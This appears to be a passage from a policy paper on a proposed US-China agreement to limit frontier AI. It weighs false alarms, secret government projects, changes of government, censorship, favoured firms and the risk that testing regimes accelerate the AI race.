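The United States and China could use the Trump-Xi incident channel for the exchange that the fourth provision requires, if they agreed that it should cover suspected breaches as well as accidents.

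#### False alarms

Suppose each government reviews the other every six months, and each review has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a breach. Over five years, the two governments would conduct 20 reviews, with a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. If the 60-day exchange cleared up four out of five false alarms, the chance of at least one going uncorrected would be 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰).

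Without the 90-day delay, a single mistake could remove both limits. If Washington suspended its limit by mistake, Beijing could truthfully say that the United States no longer had one, and suspend its own. The delay gives the government that made the mistake time to correct it. But it also keeps a country bound for three more months when its rival has acted in bad faith, which some legislators would find hard to accept.

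#### Secret projects

Governments could also evade the limit through a military laboratory or a company's in-house model. The clause covers both, but a rival would have little chance of confirming compliance. Western governments had the same difficulty with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Data-centre audits would help detect very large training runs, but they would be less useful for detecting further reinforcement learning on an existing model. A government that thought a hidden project could produce a decisive advantage would therefore be unwise to rely on the clause, and would probably refuse to pass it.

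#### A change of government

The third provision keeps the limit in place unless an official finds a breach. If the limit instead lapsed unless an official certified the rival's good behaviour, a president who opposed it could end it by doing nothing. With the provision as written, the president would need at least some evidence of a breach, though an official under pressure might accept weak evidence. A new Congress could also repeal the law.

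Policy can also change without an election. EY reports that the administration shelved an earlier draft of the June order after White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation. In China, the State Council could amend its rule without a public debate, and foreigners might learn of informal exceptions only when a restricted model appeared.

### Censorship, favoured firms and a faster race

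A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against models it dislikes for other reasons. The CAC, which would run frontier tests in China, already spends most of its effort on political content, and developers could not easily tell whether it had refused a model over pathogens or politics. The CAC can already withhold a filing, so a biological test would probably add little to its power over speech within China. But if the US government treated filing decisions as proof of Chinese restraint, it would give the filing system a respectability it now lacks abroad.

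The United States has a milder form of the same problem. A law could limit officials to considering listed AI skills, require them to give written reasons and let developers appeal to a court. Those protections are weaker if the threshold is classified, as it is under the June order, because outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

Officials could also use a limit to favor certain companies. *Frontier Safety Policies* cites a legal study by Zhang, which finds that the Chinese government makes AI policy while also investing in, supplying and buying from the industry it regulates. Washington's June restrictions on Anthropic reportedly followed a warning from another American company. Belfield argues that a high compute threshold at least spares small developers, since only a few rich companies can afford frontier training. But the threshold does not stop those companies from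 shaping the tests to suit themselves or hurt one another. Using testers with no stake in any developer, and setting the same published deadline for every application, would reduce that danger.

The hardest objection to answer is that testing and reporting rules could speed up the race. A government that tests every frontier model before release learns before anyone else which ones would be most useful for cyberattacks. Reports on data centres would also show it where to find computing power for a project of its own. Belfield's paper illustrates how close limiting frontier AI is to racing to build it. The paper considers audits and release gates, but also a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, with agreements with adversaries as the last phase. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer and more legitimate than a contest between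 companies, but Chinese leaders would more likely see it as an attempt to win the race.

Leicht argues instead that pacing could prevent a harsher crackdown and so suit people who want AI to advance. That argument may persuade American companies, but it offers Beijing nothing. A better safeguard would separate the testers from the military and intelligence agencies and bar the testers from passing on what they learn except to prevent harm. Neither country has done this. The June order put the NSA among the agencies that designed its cyber test, so a Chinese official would have good reason to ask how else the results would be used.
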